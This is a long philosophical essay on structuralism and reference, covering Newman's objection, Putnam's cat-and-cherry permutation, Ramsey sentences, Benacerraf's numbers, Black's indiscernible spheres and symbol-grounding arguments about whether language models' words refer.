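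Votsis also denies that structural knowledge is trivial. We can work out by arithmetic alone that 133 and 123 make 256, but somebody who counts two heaps of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the heaps. He argues that scientists can similarly use observation to discover a structure that set theory guarantees some relation will have. The comparison is partly fair, but somebody must separate the heaps from their surroundings before counting them. Likewise, an investigator who finds that acquaintance forms a ring must be able to tell who is acquainted with whom.

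So we can learn a lot from a structure about a relation that somebody has already singled out. Likewise, we can learn something about chairs from a category of chairs and other objects if its morphisms are particular relations between actual chairs and actual things. The remaining replies to Newman differ over how we, or the world, single out those relations.

### The cat and the cherry

Putnam's argument, which he began to develop in *Realism and Reason* (1977), challenges the assumption that our use of words settles what they refer to. We would be relying on that assumption if we tried to single out acquaintance as what the word "acquaintance" already refers to. Putnam uses Newman's construction but replaces the collection V with the original collection U in a different order.

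Suppose a world contains only a cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree. The cat is on the mat, and the cherry has fallen off the tree. We can swap the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree, and reinterpret every word to match. "Cat" now applies to the cherry, "cherry" to the cat, "mat" to the tree and "tree" to the mat. "On" used to relate only the cat to the mat, so it now relates only the cherry to the tree.

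"A cat is on a mat" is still true, because the cherry bears the new relation to the tree, and "A cherry is on a tree" is still false. Every other sentence we can build from these words also keeps its truth value. A simple sentence is true of some things exactly when its reinterpretation is true of the things we exchanged them for. "Not" and "and" preserve this agreement because they depend only on the truth of the parts, and "there is" preserves it because the exchange reaches everything in the world. We therefore can't determine from a complete list of true sentences whether "cat" refers to cats.

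In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the example to cover possible situations as well as the actual one. He defined two words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", that apply to different things depending on the facts, and left "on" with its usual meaning.

| Situation | "Cat\*" applies to | "Mat\*" applies to | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
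| Some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the situations in which a cat is on a mat. Two people could therefore say "A cat is on a mat" on the same occasions all their lives, even if one was referring to cats and the other to cats\*.

PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam meant the conclusion that "cat" might refer to cherries as a reduction to absurdity of metaphysical realism. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, says that under metaphysical realism even an ideal theory that passes every test could be false. Landini doubts that Putnam's reasoning bears on Russell at all, because it relies on a theorem about first-order theories, which generalise over things but not over properties, while Russell's logic was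 higher-order. That doubt is reasonable for another of Putnam's arguments, which concerns the size of models, but it does not affect the exchange of cats and cherries, because exchanging things also exchanges the sets that contain them, the sets of those sets, and so on.

### Leaving some words alone

Putnam reinterpreted every word except the logical ones. A more cautious structuralist may keep the words for what we can observe and let only the others vary. Frank Ramsey invented the device for this, now known as the Ramsey sentence. We write the theory as one sentence, replace each theoretical predicate with a variable, and put "there is a property such that" in front. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, borrows an example from the philosopher Grover Maxwell. The theory is that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey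 sentence is

∃X₁∃X₂ ∀x((X₁x ∧ X₂x) → a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks).

In words, there are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click. The sentence no longer mentions radium or decay. It is also very easy to satisfy, because if X₁ is a property that nothing has, the sentence is true even if no counter has ever clicked.

Serious theories contain further claims, including that some radium exists, but Demopoulos and Friedman (1985), in *Critical Notice*, extended Newman's objection to them. Suppose a theory has a model that is right about everything observable and contains as many unobservable things as the world does. We can keep the observable things fixed, match the model's unobservable things one to one with the world's, and use this matching to copy the model's relations onto the world's things. These relations make the Ramsey sentence true, whatever the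 world's unobservable things are like.

Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, gives the exact result that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of unobservable things. He complains that philosophers often misreport this as a proof that the Ramsey sentence is only about how many things exist, when the sentence also keeps everything the theory implies about what we can observe. Anyone who believes the Ramsey sentence therefore believes almost exactly what a constructive empiricist does. Constructive empiricists, following Bas van Fraassen, accept a good theory as correct about observable things but need not believe the rest.

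The result is less discouraging for everyday words, because the words we keep can limit what the replaced ones refer to. Suppose we keep "seat", "back" and "holds one person" and replace "chair" with a variable. If our theory includes the sentence "something is a chair exactly when it has a seat and a back and holds one person", the variable can only stand for the class of things with those features. If it includes only "every chair has a seat", the variable could stand for stools, saddles or nothing. Relations to some words can therefore help fix what other words refer to, and how much they help depends on how tightly the theory links the two. The words we kept must have acquired their reference in some other way.

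### Relations that people perceive

Newman himself suggested that we might directly know one relation, causal proximity, which holds when two events happen near each other or overlap. The claim that the world's events have structure W *with respect to causal proximity* would then be substantial.

Russell agreed with much of this in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, which Landini reproduces. He conceded that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and said he was somewhat ashamed of having missed the point. He said he had never meant that we know nothing but structure. He had assumed that percepts and unperceived events can overlap in space and time, and he thought that we perceive this kind of overlap among our percepts.

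Historians disagree about how much Russell gave up. Votsis writes that he abandoned pure structuralism. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Newman had found only an ambiguity, which Russell could already resolve because he held that we perceive some relations. Landini thinks Russell never changed his mind. On Landini's account, Russell conceded only that we know of a correlation between percepts and their causes, in which different percepts have different causes. We need not know that the causes are related to each other as the percepts are.

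Landini's version seems too weak to answer Newman. If we have only the correlation, we can define a relation between causes from the percepts they produce, saying that one cause comes before another if its note is lower. The causes then form a series, but only by definition, much as the teaspoon and the Moon did. To learn something about the causes, we need some grasp of a relation that holds between them whether or not anyone defines it.

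If we know directly what it is for one thing to be next to another, we can discover which things are next to which, and if the pattern has no symmetries, we can also work out which thing is which. Newman warned of two problems. We learn about proximity from pairs of percepts, and we would have to extend the idea to cover the insides of atoms. And once we admit that we know one relation directly, it is hard to explain why we don't know others. Both problems are serious for Russell's theory of physics, but neither should matter for explaining the word "chair". We don't need to extend "next to" very far to apply it to a chair and a table, and it would help to know other relations directly, such as sitting on something or tripping over it.

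Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in *The Logical Structure of the World*, published the same year as Newman's reply. He wanted to define the concepts of science by structure alone but saw that arbitrary lists of pairs would satisfy his definitions, so he restricted the definitions to "founded" relations. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, describe these as real physical relations that we can experience. They think that founded relations avoid Newman's objection, but that anyone who relies on them must give up pure structuralism.

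Carnap hoped to avoid this consequence by counting "founded" as a term of logic. But logical words like "not" and "every" work the same way when we swap all the things in the world for one another, and Putnam's proof depends on that. "Founded" is different because it depends on which things stand in a relation, and such a swap can turn a relation we experience, such as sitting on something, into an arbitrary list of pairs.

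### Natural and arbitrary classes

Newman anticipated the objection that the relation between the wasp and Belgium isn't real. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he asked whether Russell could restrict his claim to real relations.

The restriction excludes very little. Russell says that he knows the structure of the world's events, so we can name the events by their positions in that structure. Suppose there are four events, named a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that joins a to each of the other three and joins no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is not fictitious in Newman's sense. We can invent similar relations for any other structure. Russell would have to dismiss them as unimportant, but he claims to know nothing about the relations between events except where they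 hold, so he has no basis for ranking them by importance. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which Newman found absurd.

In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis sets out what he takes to be the core of Putnam's argument and explains where he thinks it fails. According to van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis's solution requires that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary, independently of anybody's theory or interests. On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation of our words has to make most of what we believe true and assign natural classes to our words where it can.

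In the four-thing world, "cat" and "cherry" alone give us no reason to prefer one interpretation, because cherries are about as natural a class as cats. But the alternative interpretation would make "on" relate a cherry to a tree it is no longer on. Lewis therefore has to compare whole interpretations, and the normal one should be clearly more natural overall.

He has more difficulty with "chair". Chairs differ in material, shape and manufacture, and the class of chairs and beanbags together is almost as natural as the class of chairs alone. Naturalness could rule out wasps and teaspoons and still leave several similar classes as candidates. "Human" is easier, since humans share an ancestry and a biology.

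Newman also argued that even if some relations are privileged, a claim about structure remains empty unless there are structures that no privileged relation has. Lewis has to meet this condition, so his natural relations must be few enough that the world could have lacked one with the structure in question.

### Causes and "just more theory"

Many philosophers would say that "cat" refers to cats and not cherries because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because "cause" is another word that can be reinterpreted along with the rest. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" remains true when "cats" applies to cherries, because "cause" then applies to a cherry and an utterance whenever the corresponding cat caused that utterance.

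Lewis thought that this missed the point. A causal theorist proposes that words refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to them, not that we should interpret them so as to make a *sentence* about causation true. A cherry doesn't stand in that relation to "cat", however we reinterpret "cause". Putnam could answer that Lewis has again used the word "cause" and assumed that it refers to causation. But Putnam could not have stated the problem without assuming that "cherry" refers to cherries.

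Putnam's retort succeeds against anyone who tries to connect a formalism to the world by adding a description of the connection. If we add an object called World and an arrow called "causes" to the furniture category, we get a bigger pattern, and Newman's construction will fit it to five other things. The retort is much less convincing as a reason to doubt that causes help to fix reference.

Causal theories have a different weakness: the use of a word has too many causes. Some philosophers have argued that physicists who wrote about the ether were referring to whatever produced the effects that led them to introduce the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Larry Laudan's objection that this makes reference trivially easy. Aristotle, writing about the natural motion of bodies, could turn out to have been referring to paths in curved spacetime. When somebody says "chair", the causes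 include the chair, its front surface, the light it reflects and the carpenter who made it. A causal theorist has to explain why the word refers to the chair rather than to the other causes, and will probably do so by appealing to what speakers believe about chairs or to which classes are natural, which brings back part of another reply.

### What the laws of nature can add

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed in 2006 that structural realists add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. Smithson explains their idea with a theory on which things have some hidden property exactly when they have a certain observable one. The ordinary Ramsey sentence is trivially true here, because the variable can stand for a list of everything that actually has the observable property. If the connection has to hold as a matter of law, that list no longer works, because different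 things would have the observable property in other physically possible situations.

But we can define the hidden property with a different list for each physically possible situation, just as Putnam defined "cat\*" separately for different situations. To exclude such properties, Melia and Saatsi would need to restrict what the variables may stand for. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their solution effectively requires this restriction, which they reject.

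Smithson raises two more problems. The first is that scientists revise their views about what is necessary along with the rest of their theories. Physicists once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two bodies, but they now know that it breaks down for extremely massive ones. A structural realist who wants to believe only what survives such changes can't safely include claims about necessity. The second is that we need to understand a theory before we can tell which phrase to add. Lawlike correlation suits the spin of an electron and the force on it in a magnetic field, while a stricter kind of necessity suits water and H₂O, and we can't tell from the bare structure which one applies.

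Claims about what could happen are more helpful when their words already refer to things. Frigg and Votsis repeat Willard Quine's example that the creatures with hearts are the same as the creatures with kidneys, so a list of them can't distinguish the two descriptions. Considering possible creatures does distinguish them, because an animal could have one organ without the other. Similarly, we can exclude a cardboard replica of a chair that nobody has sat on by requiring that a chair would bear a person's weight, but not by checking a record of who has sat on what.

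### What each reply adds to bare relations

| Reply | What it adds | What it leaves open for "chair" |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's concession | At least one relation that people perceive | How far that relation reaches beyond what they perceive |
| Carnap's founded relations | A restriction to relations that people can experience | Which of these relations the description concerns |
| Lewis's naturalness | A division between natural and arbitrary classes that exists whatever anyone thinks | Which of several neighbouring classes is the class of chairs |
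| Causal theories | Actual links from things to people's uses of words | Which of the many causes the word refers to |
| Melia and Saatsi's operators | Claims about what must or would happen | Which properties the variables may stand for |
| Interpreted words in a Ramsey sentence | Some vocabulary that already refers | How that vocabulary came to refer |
| Lutz's second reading | Particular relations whose structure we then describe | Which things occupy which positions, if the pattern has symmetries |

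A formalism can represent every item in the middle column, but only by adding to the pattern. These additions work only if, in reality, people perceive the relations, the classes are natural, and the chairs cause people to talk about them.

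## Why numbers may be pure structure and chairs may not

In arithmetic, it does no harm that the same structure fits many different collections of things. Newman's construction can arrange any endless list of things as a copy of the number series, and mathematicians could do all their sums with the copy. In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) argued from this that a number is nothing more than a position in a structure. His argument is probably the best case for the relational view, but it implies that the view holds for chairs only if a chair is also nothing more than a position in a structure.

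### Ernie, Johnny and the number 3

Benacerraf imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, whose fathers teach them set theory before they teach them to count. Each father then tells his son which sets are the numbers. Both boys start with the set whose only member is the empty set, ∅, and call it 1. Ernie learns that the number after x is the set that contains x and all the members of x, while Johnny learns that it is the set that contains only x.

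| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Both boys can prove the usual laws of arithmetic, and both can count, since a set has n members exactly when they can match its members one to one with the numbers from 1 to n. But they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie thinks it is, because each of his numbers contains all the smaller ones. Johnny thinks 17 has only one member, 16. When they ask people who have used numbers all their lives, the question baffles those people.

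If 3 is a set, it has to be some particular set, and it can't be both Ernie's and Johnny's. Benacerraf thinks that if one boy were right, there would have to be a reason to prefer his answer. But the two accounts differ only in ways unconnected to how anyone uses number words. He concludes that numbers are not sets, then extends the argument to objects of any kind, because any sequence can serve as the numbers, provided we can always work out which of two members comes later. On his view, to be 3 is just to come after 1 and 2 and before 4, 5 and the rest, and so "The whole system performs the job or nothing does".

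Avron and Grabmayr (2023) argue in *Breaking the Tie*, partly from mathematical practice, that Ernie's sets, which are due to John von Neumann, are better than Johnny's, which are due to Ernst Zermelo. Ernie's sets are convenient because 17 has seventeen members and "less than" is the same as "is a member of". But this convenience probably doesn't reveal what people were talking about when they counted sheep long before set theory existed.

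### What isomorphic objects have in common

In *Structuralism, Invariance, and Univalence*, Awodey (2014) gives a general way to separate the features that matter from the ones the boys quarrel about. He calls a property structural if, whenever an object has it, every isomorphic object has it too. Pairing Ernie's numbers with Johnny's in order preserves 1 and the step to the next number, so the two systems are isomorphic. "Has a first element" is a structural property of such a system, but "its third element is a member of its seventeenth" is not.

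It follows that isomorphic objects share all their structural properties, though Awodey points out that this is trivial given his definition of "structural". More usefully, mathematicians can recognise many structural properties without checking them one by one. All categorical properties are structural, and so is any property that we can define in constructive type theory, a formal language that can replace set theory. A property defined in set theory may not be structural. For example, "∅ is a member of X" is true of {∅} and false of {{∅}}, although both sets have one member and are therefore isomorphic.

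Awodey answers Benacerraf by saying that mathematical objects are whole structures, such as the number system with its zero and successor operation, and that particular numbers are not objects. On this view, Ernie and Johnny have the same object, and they have nothing further to settle.

Awodey also describes how Vladimir Voevodsky's Univalence Axiom makes this point part of logic. The axiom, which mathematicians can add to type theory but not to ordinary set theory, implies that isomorphic structures are identical. Awodey says that mathematics has no sharper notion of identity, and that whether two equivalent objects are "really" identical in some stronger sense is a question outside mathematics. A shopkeeper uses a stronger sense when counting two identical-looking chairs as two items in stock.

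### Hellman's question about existence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* observes that Benacerraf left open what an abstract structure is. Hellman (2003), in *Does Category Theory Provide a Framework for Mathematical Structuralism?*, argues that category theory doesn't address the question. On the usual reading, the axioms of set theory assert that certain things exist, including an infinite set. The axioms for a category work like the definition of a group. They specify what would count as a category, and "by themselves they assert nothing". This leaves open where categories come from and where they live, which Hellman calls the problem of the home address.

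He adds, as the logician Solomon Feferman had before him, that we can't explain what a category is without the ideas of a collection and of an operation on its members. A category theorist might reply that composition just means the familiar composition of functions, and that every theory has to start somewhere. But Awodey can't use functions to explain what the axioms are about, because he wrote in 1996 that the morphisms of a category need not be functions and its objects need not have elements.

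Logic doesn't obviously help either. A standard theorem guarantees that something satisfies the axioms if they are consistent, but Hellman replies that logicians normally prove this theorem within set theory, and that the resulting model may be far too small for the mathematics of continuous functions. Without an independent claim about existence, every theorem becomes a conditional of the form "if something satisfies the axioms, then it has a certain property." If nothing satisfies them, all such conditionals are true, even pairs whose conclusions contradict each other.

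Awodey answers that he was not trying to supply a foundation. According to *Exploring Categorical Structuralism* (2004), his framework could rest on any of many foundations. *On three arguments against categorical structuralism* quotes him describing the project as closer to "bridge-building than foundation-building". A theorem about groups is useful wherever somebody finds a group, and the person who proves it can leave others to find the groups. This seems a fair defence of category theory as a way of doing mathematics, and Hellman himself accepts that working mathematicians can work this way.

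The same defence would be odd for chairs, because a conditional theory of chairs would be just as correct in a world without any. Hellman's remedy is to assume only that suitable structures are *possible*. That may be enough for arithmetic, but a cashier needs an actual chair to sit on.

### Two chairs of the same make

Suppose a factory builds two chairs from one drawing. An engineer could represent them in a category whose objects are parts and assemblies and whose morphisms show how one fits into another. The two chairs will be isomorphic, and will remain so if she adds materials and loads, even though they are separate chairs.

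The shared structure can be rich. Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, borrows Michael Redhead's distinction between abstract and concrete structure. A house and its blueprint share only an abstract structure, because walls are not lines. Two things share a concrete structure if their parts also have the same kinds of properties and stand in the same kinds of relations. Our chairs share a concrete structure, since both have wooden legs that hold up a seat. But Chakravartty notes that more than one set of things can have the same concrete structure, so it need not belong to just one chair.

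A category may contain two isomorphic objects, so the engineer can draw both chairs. However, category theorists usually treat equivalent categories as the same, and Hellman points out that equivalence doesn't preserve the number of copies of an object. A category with two isomorphic chairs is equivalent to one with a single chair. The engineer can keep the count by representing the pair as a two-element set, which is a single object in the category of sets. But one function swaps the two elements, and the category doesn't determine which element is the chair by the door.

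The Univalence Axiom leads to the same choice. It identifies isomorphic structures but doesn't merge the members of a set, so two isomorphic chairs count as two if we treat them as members of a set and as one if we treat each as a structure in its own right.

Benacerraf distinguishes physical objects from numbers by how we tell them apart. We look at colour, history, mass and position to find out whether we have seen one lamppost or two, whereas with numbers we ask whether each is prime or greater than 17. He argues that when ordinary objects form a sequence, we must be able to tell them apart without relying on their places in it. If we move the third chair in a row to the front, it's still the same chair. But we can't move the number 3 to a place between 7 and 8, because having its place in the number sequence is all there is to being 3.

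### Black's spheres and Strawson's duplicate

Adding more relations, such as where each chair stands, might fix the engineer's description, but even including every relation would not help in the universe that Max Black's 1952 dialogue *The Identity of Indiscernibles* describes. That universe contains only two spheres of pure iron, with the same size, temperature and colour. Each is the same distance from the other, and every description that fits one also fits the other. When one speaker asks the other to consider one of the spheres, *a*, the other asks which one he means.

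Each sphere in Black's universe is, say, two miles from a sphere, and nothing is two miles from itself, so there must be at least two spheres. We can therefore use relations to count the spheres, but we can't use them to pick one out, because an exact symmetry exchanges the spheres, like the one that exchanges Chair and Stool in the furniture category.

P. F. Strawson raised a related difficulty about our own universe in *Individuals* (1959). Suppose we describe a chair by its room, the street outside and the surrounding country. However much detail we add, a distant region of the universe might match the description perfectly.

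Strawson's solution is that we can point at some things and place the rest by their distance and direction from those, so we don't refer by general description alone. In the distant region, a person exactly like us may be pointing at a chair exactly like ours. We would both give the same descriptions but refer to different chairs, because we are pointing at different chairs. Drawing the pointing as an extra arrow would help no more than adding an arrow called "causes" did, because our connection to our chair comes from the actual pointing, which happens here.

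### The kind "human" and this human

These examples concern particulars, but much of what we say concerns kinds. We can know that both of Black's spheres are iron spheres without singling either one out. If Strawson's distant region contains people with our anatomy and abilities, a rule against killing humans can protect them and us equally, and nobody needs a description that distinguishes a person from her duplicate to apply the rule.

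Promises and debts depend on which individual is involved. If Ann owes Bob ten pounds, she can't settle the debt by paying Bob's duplicate, even if no general description could tell the two men apart. "Bob" has to refer to this particular human, while "human" only has to separate humans from other things. So the relational view has a better chance with "human" than with "Bob", provided its relations already refer to something, as Newman's objection requires.

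The distinction between kinds and particulars is not perfectly sharp, however. Biologists often treat a species as a lineage. If being human means descending from a certain population that once lived on Earth, Bob's duplicate is not human, because the duplicate's ancestors belonged to another population on another planet. The kind would then depend on particulars that no description in general terms could single out. This problem doesn't arise if "human" refers to how an organism is built and lives.

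### Can there be structure without objects?

Some philosophers of physics would say we worry too much about which object is which. All electrons have the same mass and charge, and quantum theory gives us no way to track individual electrons in an atom. Ontic structural realists conclude that structure is more fundamental than objects. The radical ones hold that relations in the physical world exist without any objects to stand in them. Critics answer that this is incoherent, since a relation needs something to relate.

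In 2013, Jonathan Bain argued that the idea of relations without things to relate seems incoherent because of set theory. Set theorists define a relation on a collection as a set of ordered pairs of its members, so they can't mention the relation without mentioning the members. Category theorists never have to refer to an object's members, and Bain suggested that a physical theory written in category theory could describe structure without referring to the things that have it.

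In *No categorial support for radical ontic structural realism*, Lam and Wuthrich (2013) reply that category theory supports the radical view no better than set theory does. There are good reasons to agree. Every morphism has a source and a target, so although we removed the things inside the objects, the objects themselves seem to take their place. A mathematician can define categories using morphisms alone, with identity morphisms in place of objects, but the other morphisms must then begin and end at the identity morphisms. The elements of a set can also be recovered as functions from the one-element set.

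Others have since defended Bain, and Chen (2024) argues in *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism* that type theory with the Univalence Axiom suits ontic structuralism better than rival frameworks. But even a perfect notation without names for objects would not prove that objects don't exist. If a shop's stock list records only how many chairs of each model are in stock, the shop still contains individual chairs.

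### A web with no duplicates

The structuralist's best answer is that Black's universe is possible but is not the one we live in. Our two chairs left the factory at different times, stand at different distances from the window and have held different people. Chakravartty quotes Grover Maxwell, who counted temporal succession and causal connection among the structural properties of things. If the web of relations includes these, every actual chair may well have a position that no other chair shares. Even one pebble added to Black's universe, nearer to one sphere than to the other, would give each sphere a unique description.

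This is very plausible for everyday objects, but it depends on how the world happens to be and may have exceptions. If space is infinite and matter is scattered through it at random, as some cosmologists suppose, then any finite region probably has exact copies somewhere. Two copies could differ in their surroundings, so describing more of the surroundings could exclude some copies, but no finite description would exclude them all.

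A unique position also doesn't make a chair the same thing as its position. If a customer had bought the other chair of the pair, each chair would have had a different history and ended up in the other's kitchen. The structuralist can reply that we follow a chair along a continuous path from the workshop, and that this path is a relational fact too. That explains well how we keep track of a chair over time, but it accounts less well for the possibility that the customer had chosen the other chair, because each chair could have followed the other's path from the shop onwards.

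People can also refer to a chair without knowing enough of its relations to single it out. Someone in an unfamiliar room who asks for "that chair" may not know where it came from or who has sat on it, and may be unable to describe it in a way that excludes the one beside it. But she can point at it, and the person next to her will usually bring the right one.

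## The charge that relations among symbols are only syntax

A person who points at a chair is connected to it in a way that her description of it may not be. Supporters of the grounding objection usually rely on thought experiments in which someone handles symbols without that connection. The most famous, John Searle's Chinese room, is mainly about understanding rather than reference.

### The room and the robot

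In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although this wasn't stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits locked in a room. People outside pass him a story and some questions in Chinese, and he follows English rules that tell him which characters to pass back, given the shapes of the ones he received. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He argues roughly as follows:

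1. Searle could follow any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of Chinese.
2. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

He concludes that the program's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that rules determine how they combine by shape, but they don't stand for anything.

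Some critics reply that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The critics can insist that a system inside the man understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle finds this absurd, but he relies more on intuition than on argument.

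Others propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this concedes part of his case, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only characters. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says that, on Searle's view, the added cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese".

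This argument is convincing about what the man understands, but less convincing about what the characters refer to. A thermometer understands nothing, but it indicates the temperature of a particular room because it hangs there. Similarly, if one character reaches the man only when a chair is in front of the camera, and his replies make the robot sit down, then that character has a link to chairs that it lacked in the sealed room, even if he doesn't know about it.

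### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how symbols could get a meaning that doesn't depend on somebody else interpreting them. Harnad imagines a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of characters using others, and looking those up leads to still more characters. A learner who starts with no meanings will never gain any if a definition can only pass on the meanings of the words in it.

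Harnad thinks learning Chinese as a *second* language this way would be difficult but possible. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on the language and experience of the world they already have. He adds in a footnote that a first-language learner would do no better with all of Chinese literature. If Harnad is right, more text can help a learner match new vocabulary to concepts she already has, but can't give her her first concepts.

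Harnad's solution ties some words to perception in two steps. A horse casts a pattern on the eye, and the brain forms an "iconic representation", a copy that preserves the pattern's shape. We can compare these copies to judge how alike two horses look. Recognising something as a horse also requires a "categorical representation", which keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them, such as donkeys. He suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples, given feedback about the right names.

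Once people have learned some words without relying on definitions, they can use those words to learn others. For example, if we define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", somebody who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra without having seen one before. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) represents a dictionary as a graph and examines how large this starting vocabulary has to be. If it includes enough of the defining words, people can look up the others without an endless search.

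"Chair" may be harder to ground than "horse". An office chair and a deckchair look quite different, and they have sitting in common more than shape. Harnad expects movement to matter as much as perception but doesn't work out its role. He also describes the learned features as provisional, since they only separate a category from the alternatives the learner has met so far.

According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's argument has a narrower target than Searle's. Searle's argument is about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, and he applies it to both neural networks and programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad applies his only to the symbol-manipulating programs, and he thinks the problem he raises has a solution.

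### The same thoughts about different liquids

Even when a learner has grounded her words, what they refer to may not be determined by what is in her head. Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975) describes Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Oscar, who lives there, has a counterpart on Earth.

1. Oscar and his counterpart are in the same psychological state, if we describe only what is inside them.
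2. Oscar's word "water" applies to XYZ, and his counterpart's applies to H₂O.
3. Therefore, what is inside a speaker doesn't determine what the speaker's words apply to.

Philosophers had often assumed both that knowing a word's meaning is a psychological state and that the meaning determines what the word applies to. Putnam concludes that no notion of meaning can satisfy both assumptions. His argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water, according to teaching notes from the University of Washington. Somebody who thinks "water" covers any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes can reject that intuition.

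The Twin Earth case differs from Putnam's permutation argument, which reinterprets one speaker's words while keeping the world fixed. Its two speakers live in different surroundings, and each speaker's word has a definite reference. If the intuition is right, two people's concepts could match in every internal relation and still refer to different things.

How well an internal pattern of relations captures a word's meaning may depend on how much the word's use depends on what a thing is made of, and it seems to do better with "chair" than with "human". If carpenters on Twin Earth used a wood with an unfamiliar chemistry, most people would probably still call the results chairs. They might hesitate to call creatures human if the creatures looked and behaved like us but had a completely different biology.

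### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) apply the objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at detecting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

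The octopus can make small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. But it has never connected the word "coconut" with any object and could not pick out a coconut. When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which concerns something outside language. Their argument is:

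1. To learn meaning is to learn how expressions relate to something outside language.
2. The octopus observes only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn such a relation by observing only the expressions.
4. Therefore, the octopus can't learn meaning.

They also predict that the octopus will eventually be found out. When they gave the request about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its output began "You're not going to get away with this!" Language models now handle such requests far better, so GPT-2's failure is no longer good evidence for the prediction. But many current models also learn from images, from running programs or from people's ratings, so their success doesn't refute an argument about learning from text alone.

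Bender and Koller's argument is weakest in another of their examples. They claim that a model trained only on the text of Java programs, without ever seeing one run, couldn't learn what the programs do. Colleagues objected that published code includes unit tests, which list inputs together with the outputs a program should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could use these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they call the result partial grounding. Yet unit tests are text too. A program's inputs and outputs are often symbols, so a text can contain both the program and what it produces, whereas it can't contain a physical object such as a coconut.

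### Meaning as use in inference

Defenders begin by denying that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. Wilfrid Sellars and, later, Robert Brandom developed inferentialism, the view that a sentence's meaning lies in its use in reasoning. On this view, understanding "this is a chair" means knowing what would justify saying it and what follows from it, such as that this is furniture and that somebody could sit on it. Conceptual-role semantics applies a similar idea to thoughts. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport defends a pure version against Searle, arguing that syntax is enough for semantics because an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions.

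In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that Bender and Koller assume, without demonstrating, that reference is the key to meaning. We understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though we can't point to either, and we can reason about a king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist. Concrete words raise a similar difficulty. If a country issued postage stamps that were made of clear glass, larger than a house or only available online, we would still recognise them as stamps, though nobody learned the word by considering all these cases. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that we recognise a stamp by its role as something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have the letter delivered.

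Like the chairs that nobody has built yet, these examples count against identifying a word's meaning with a list of things, but they don't show that a vocabulary can do without reference. We can work out that a king of San Francisco would live in San Francisco because "San Francisco" refers to a city. The role of "stamp" helps us find stamps if we can already recognise letters and payments.

They also argue that the symbol AND means "and" only because it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. But AND gives TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE, and OR gives FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so swapping TRUE and FALSE throughout the table for AND produces the table for OR. The unlabelled pattern therefore fits "or" as well as "and" until we know which value people aim at when they assert something.

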